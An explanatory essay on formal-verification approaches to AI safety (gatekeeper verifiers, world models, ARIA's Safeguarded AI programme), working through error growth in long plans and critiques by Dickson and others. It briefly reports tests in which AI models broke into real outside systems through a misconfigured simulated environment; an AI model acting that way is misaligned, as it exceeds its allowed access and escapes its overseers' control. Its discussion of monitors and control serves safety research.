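In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want powerful AI systems to run only as proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a formal specification. Secure hardware would check such a proof before a drone could fly, a DNA synthesiser could operate or a chip could run a program. An untrusted AI system could write both the code and the proof, because an invalid proof would fail the check. The checker can be very small, and one for the Metamath proof language takes 300 lines of code.

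Tegmark and Omohundro set no limit on the horizon and leave most of the physical modelling to future work. They suggest checking proofs either in advance or while the system acts. Their list of unsolved problems includes proving that bad outcomes have probabilities below a set limit, and bounding the error when a computation represents a physical system. That error is part of the δ in the recursion for error growth.

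*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches with three components. A world model predicts the effects of the AI system's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the actions against both. The paper's definition requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, "if feasible", to over-approximate them.

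The verifier can prove that harm is impossible, give an upper bound on the probability of harm, or give an estimate that approaches a correct bound as the computation continues. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and call for level 8 or higher where strong guarantees are necessary. Estimates that converge only eventually are at levels 6 and 7.

The world model can be a set of models or a probability distribution over them. It can also include Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to. For example, it can list things a person might do, and the verifier then has to check the plan against all of them. The horizon is adjustable, so an AI system could operate for a fixed period and then shut down or enter a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

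Their examples range from translating computer code to an AI agent that designs geoengineering measures and verifies that they will stabilise the climate.

### ARIA's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple set up. ARIA (2024) described the original aim as a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials.

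In August 2024, *Safeguarded AI V1.2* widened the range of guarantees that ARIA would fund. The machine-learning part of the programme could now include estimates that are correct only asymptotically, provided they used adversarial training. Such an estimate improves with more computation, but nobody knows how wrong it is at any given moment.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled most of that part. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models would soon have many of the necessary abilities without special training. Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page. The revised plan, which the new programme director, Nora Ammann, set out in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), moves £18 million to open-source tools that people and AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann adds that timely international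 agreement on a gatekeeper system has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that control power grids, water systems and air traffic. Applications to power grids themselves, medical devices and aircraft come later. The specifications can still include upper bounds on the probability of harm, and the models can include Knightian uncertainty. Ammann says the aim for scientific models, such as climate models, may have to shift from correctness to consistency. A consistent climate model can still give wrong predictions.

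The change moves the programme's early work to software, where models can be exact and a single invariant can often cover an unlimited horizon. Neither Dalrymple nor Ammann gives error growth as a reason for the change.

### A 200-step plan

The history of reachability analysis suggests a pessimistic argument about long plans:

1. A long plan has many steps.
2. Its environment has many variables.
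3. The world model is slightly wrong at every step.
4. The errors grow, so the enclosure soon includes unsafe states and the proof fails.

Suppose an AI system plans 200 one-minute adjustments to a chemical reactor. The plan keeps the temperature at or below 150 °C, and the contents become dangerous above 155 °C, so the margin is 5 °C. For every state the plan might visit, the world model predicts the temperature one minute ahead to within 0.01 °C.

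In some reactors, a warmer mixture reacts faster and gives off more heat, so deviations from the plan can grow. If they grow by 5% per step, λ = 1.05 and the bound reaches 5.06 °C after 67 steps and 3,458 °C after 200. If strong cooling makes deviations shrink by 5% per step instead, the bound never exceeds 0.2 °C.

| Behaviour of deviations | Largest error in 200 steps | Steps proved safe |
|---|---|---|
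| Grow by 5% per step | 3,458 °C | 66 |
| Neither grow nor shrink | 2 °C | 200 |
| Shrink by 5% per step | 0.2 °C | any number |
| Grow by 5%, with feedback at every step | 0.4 °C | any number |
| Grow by 5%, with a new prediction every 10 steps | 0.29 °C | 10 at a time |

The last two rows assume a sensor accurate to 0.1 °C. With feedback, the controller removes 10% of the measured deviation at each step, which turns 5% growth into 5% shrinkage. The sensor's error adds at most 0.01 °C per step. In the last row, the program only measures the temperature and predicts the next ten steps from that measurement. The reactor can still drift from the original plan, so the system must replan after each measurement and keep a fallback ready, such as emergency cooling.

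The model would have to be accurate to 0.000014 °C, about 700 times better than assumed, to cover all 200 steps of the unstable reactor without feedback or new measurements.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a probabilistic guarantee for plans that are provably safe in a world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a K-step plan is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^K. For ε = 0.001 and K = 200, this is 81.9%, which leaves a risk of up to 18.1%. Reducing the risk to at most 1% over the same 200 steps requires ε to be about 0.00005.

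The rule requires ε to hold at every step, whatever happened earlier. Without that condition, the errors at different steps could all occur in different runs, and the guarantee would fall to 1 − Kε, or 80%.

The rule also assumes that the plan is already provably safe in the model. Suppose the model predicts the reactor's temperature to within 0.01 °C, except for a 0.1% chance of a larger error. The program still has to carry an error of up to 0.01 °C through 200 steps, so on the unstable reactor the proof fails before the rule can apply. A probabilistic bound avoids the factor λ only if the model predicts nearly the right probability distribution for the next state, as the kε bound assumes.

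### Where the argument is strong

The number of steps matters less if the program can prove safety with an invariant set or recheck the plan as it goes. Rechecking requires a safe fallback throughout. A reactor may have emergency cooling, but nobody could quickly restore the earlier climate if a geoengineering plan went wrong, so a proof for such a plan would have to cover decades from the start. The proof might still be able to bound average temperatures, because that does not require predicting each day's weather.

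The number of variables matters mainly when they interact strongly. If a plant has 100 separate reactors, the worst-case temperature bound for each is the same as before, but the probabilistic guarantee is weaker because it fails if any reactor has an error. With ε = 0.001 for each reactor, the chance of at least one error can reach 10% per step. At that rate, the kε bound reaches 100% after ten steps and no longer guarantees anything.

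Programs have analyzed a linear heat model with a billion variables. But the nonlinear systems with neural controllers in the 2026 competition had at most 12 variables, and several of them were too hard for most or all of the tools. An economy or a city has far more variables, many of which interact, and nobody has equations for most of them.

Model error is hard to avoid outside software, and tests alone cannot establish a δ for every state in the enclosure. This is especially difficult when the model includes people. If a person has two choices at each step, 200 steps give about 1.6·10⁶⁰ possible histories. A program can cover them all with one enclosure, but if any allowed choice leads to harm, the plan is unsafe in the model. If the model excludes unlikely choices, the proof does not apply when someone makes one.

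The argument depends on how fast model error grows, because an error that is harmless in a contracting system ruins the proof in an unstable one. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world may be too chaotic to model by arguing that a dangerous AI system would have to carry out complicated plans reliably. If that is possible, they say, sufficiently accurate world models should be possible too.

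A system can reliably reach a distant goal by responding to feedback instead of predicting far ahead, just as a driver can cross a country without predicting the traffic. An AI system could pursue a harmful goal the same way, adjusting its actions as events unfold. It also needs only one way to succeed, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Making the assumptions explicit helps people criticise them, but does not make them strong enough to support a proof.

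### Plans in digital environments

Many AI plans consist of commands to software. A digital system moves between discrete states, and its code can serve as an exact model, so δ can be zero. Changing one bit can have no effect or change everything that follows, so there may also be no useful notion of a small error, in which case the recursion with λ and δ does not apply.

The difficulty is the number of states. A system with 50 yes-or-no variables can have up to 2⁵⁰ states, or about 10¹⁵, and each additional variable doubles that limit. This growth is called state explosion. Even a short, exact model can have too many states to list. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a few pages, but the game has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions.

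A program that cannot list all the states has to merge some of them, which can add unreachable states, as wrapping does. Suppose 50 computers in a ring share one token, and only the computer that holds it may write to a database. At each step, the holder either keeps the token or passes it to the next computer. The system is unsafe if two computers hold a token at once.

After one step, either the first or the second computer has the token, so there are two reachable states. A program that stores each computer's possible values separately records only that each one may or may not have the token. This allows four combinations, including one in which both have it, which causes a false alarm. The number of unreachable combinations then grows quickly.

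| Step | Reachable states | States after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 2,048 |
| 49 | 50 | 1.1·10¹⁵ |

The growth stops at step 49, when the merged set includes every combination and therefore rules nothing out. Unlike an interval, which can keep widening without limit, the set can't grow any further because the system has a finite number of states.

The remedies are similar too. If the program records which values each pair of computers can hold together, it stores 1,225 pairs and can rule out states with two tokens, much as a zonotope preserves relationships that a box loses. An invariant is simpler. Passing a token never changes the number of tokens, so a ring that starts with one token still has one after any number of steps, however many computers it contains.

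Proofs of this kind work for real software. Ammann cites the operating-system kernel seL4, one of several verified components that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers in a US research programme, including attacks on a helicopter. The effort such proofs require has grown steeply with the size of the software, but ARIA hopes AI agents can change this.

Even an exact model of software omits everything outside the software. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described tests in which AI models broke into real outside systems because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly simulated environment to the internet.

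### Making plans easier to prove safe

A gatekeeper needs only one useful plan that it can prove safe, not a proof for every safe plan, and the planner can look for plans with feedback, wide margins and frequent opportunities to stop. Training for verifiability has already extended proofs for a lane-following controller from 8 steps to 80. However, the gatekeeper rejects many plans that are safe but hard to verify, and companies will want to bypass it if those plans are much more profitable than the ones it approves.

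Another option is to use a coarser world model. Dalrymple and colleagues require such a model to be a sound abstraction, meaning that everything the real system can do corresponds to something the model can do. The model can leave out details as long as it covers all their effects.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) gives an example from biology. To prove that a virus cannot infect people, a program might compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check that no pair would let the virus into a cell. These many separate checks replace a simulation of the whole body over time. The test would raise false alarms, rejecting some useful gene therapies. It also covers only one kind of harm, since a dangerous sequence could reach human cells in other ways, such as through gene editing.

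We need a reason to believe that a coarse abstraction is sound. Ammann also mentions Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to learn to beat most human players, but nobody had a guaranteed bound on its error. A safety proof would need either a proven bound δ on that error or a monitor that switches to a backup controller when the ball's behaviour departs from the predictions.

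Ammann proposes shortening the horizon with black-box simplex, which resembles online verification. An advanced AI controller normally runs the system, and a simple baseline controller stands by. The program checks that, for at least the next two steps, the baseline controller will still be able to bring the system to safety. If the check fails, the baseline controller takes over.

The advanced controller therefore needs only short proofs, but engineers must still prove that the baseline controller is safe from every recoverable state for as long as it may be in charge. That proof is easier because they can choose a simple controller with a known invariant set. A baseline controller does not help when an action has irreversible effects that appear only years later.

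Probabilistic guarantees don't require excluding every conceivable failure. They are useful when people accept a stated level of risk and the model's ε is small enough for the horizon. Estimates with only asymptotic guarantees are weaker, and Ammann concedes that they can miss a whole class of outcomes.

### What better proof search can change

An attempt to prove a plan safe can fail because nobody has found the proof, because the method gives loose bounds, or because the model really can reach an unsafe state. AI can help greatly with finding proofs and improving the method, but in the third case no valid proof exists.

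In the stable reactor, cooling shrinks a deviation x by 5%, so the next deviation is x − 0.05·x plus the new error. Because of the dependency problem, interval arithmetic multiplies the width by 1.05 instead of 0.95, so a naive program computes the same useless bound of 3,458 °C for the stable reactor as for the unstable one.

An AI system could repair this proof by rewriting the expression as 0.95·x. It could also propose an invariant set in which the deviation is at most 0.2 °C. The check takes one line, because 0.95·0.2 + 0.01 = 0.2. No such set exists for the unstable reactor without feedback, because a deviation of m can become 1.05·m + 0.01, which is larger than m for every positive m. In the model, the temperature can pass 155 °C, so no AI system, however capable, can produce a valid proof. An AI system could still help by designing a feedback controller that makes a proof possible.

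Tegmark and Omohundro describe verification as a search for proofs that are quick to check, and AI systems have become very good at such searches. Lance Fortnow reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation" that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. Ammann plans to have AI search for barrier functions and similar certificates, which a small trusted program would check. Ammann expects that a certificate for a neural controller on a power grid may be tractable where a conventional proof is not.

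Dividing a proof into parts can also make it much easier to find. In Tegmark and Omohundro's simplified calculation, finding a proof of length 2n may require searching 2^(2n) candidates, while finding two separate proofs of length n requires searching only 2^n + 2^n. For n = 50, this reduces the search from about 10³⁰ candidates to about 2·10¹⁵. A long plan can be divided in the same way if every state reachable at the end of one part is an allowed starting state for the next. In the unstable reactor without feedback, the range of possible temperatures widens in every part, so the division does not help.

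Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property of a system with finitely many states has no proof, there must be a way for it to fail, and a powerful AI system may find it. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which every statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. But the theorem does not limit the proof's length, and in the worst case the proof might have to check 2^n states one by one. And if the world model over-approximates reality, the failure may exist only in the model, like the false alarm about the braking car.

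### Dickson's critique and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), the best-known case against these proposals, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world, so physical systems will at best have guarantees about rough approximations "over short periods of time". For example, the formal verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars covered errors in the program but not the landing itself. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

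Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats or measure their starting conditions. In 2022, a leading simulation of one unusually simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to have its full effect. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Ammann replies that a sound model does not need such precision. To prove that a temperature stays below 50 °C, a program can start from a range of possible conditions, without the exact value at any moment. Reachability analysis works this way, and it is a good answer for systems in which uncertainty stays bounded. In a chaotic system, the range soon covers everything the system could do. Ammann accepts this limit and says the approach suits domains that scientists understand well and chaos does not dominate. Ammann excludes chatbots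 and most problems that depend on the actions of individual people.

Ammann calls it an "open question" how far ahead a program can verify a policy, but argues that even short guarantees would be valuable. The record of online verification supports that argument for systems that can always return to a safe state.

Some of the disagreement is about what advocates of these proposals promise. Dickson says most of them want proofs of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe, in a comment on Dickson's essay, replies that the specification can include probabilities of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues allow this, so Dickson's criticism applies better to Tegmark and Omohundro, who argue that only proofs can make AI controllable.

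DNA synthesis is a similar case. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that an AI system for biochemical design should produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro later explained, in a comment on Ammann's post, that the machine would only check each sequence against a list approved by a safety board. A program can prove that a machine follows such a list without predicting what any sequence will do in a body, but the proof doesn't cover the board's judgement about biology.

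Hatfield-Dodds objects more broadly that using a world model replaces the original problem with another, which is showing that the model matches reality. This can still help if the model is simpler than the AI system. A neural network with billions of parameters is far beyond current verification tools, while a world model for a reactor may have a few equations. But Hatfield-Dodds is right that no proof within the model can establish δ or ε.

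Dickson expects AI to help more with finding proofs than with modelling. AI's progress in mathematics since 2024 fits his forecast about proofs. Ammann expects AI to help with modelling too, by drafting models, finding gaps in them and extracting hypotheses from scientific papers. This could make modelling much faster, but measuring a model's error would still require observations of the real system.

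Another comment on Ammann's post, apparently by Hatfield-Dodds, called it "risible" to claim that sound and non-vacuous over-approximations are feasible. This is too strong as a general claim, since reachability programs have computed such over-approximations for vehicles, circuits and quadrotors. The objection is more plausible for open environments with many people, for which neither Ammann nor the other proponents have produced an example of such an over-approximation. When one commenter asked for a sound over-approximation of human psychology, another suggested assuming that no message shorter than N bits can manipulate a person, but admitted that nobody knows a safe value for N.

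A proof about a model depends on the model's assumptions, and a runtime monitor can detect when some of them fail. Monitoring can therefore be useful even with a proof, although the same critic argued that a real guarantee would make it pointless. The monitor is useful only if it detects the failure while a safe response is still possible.
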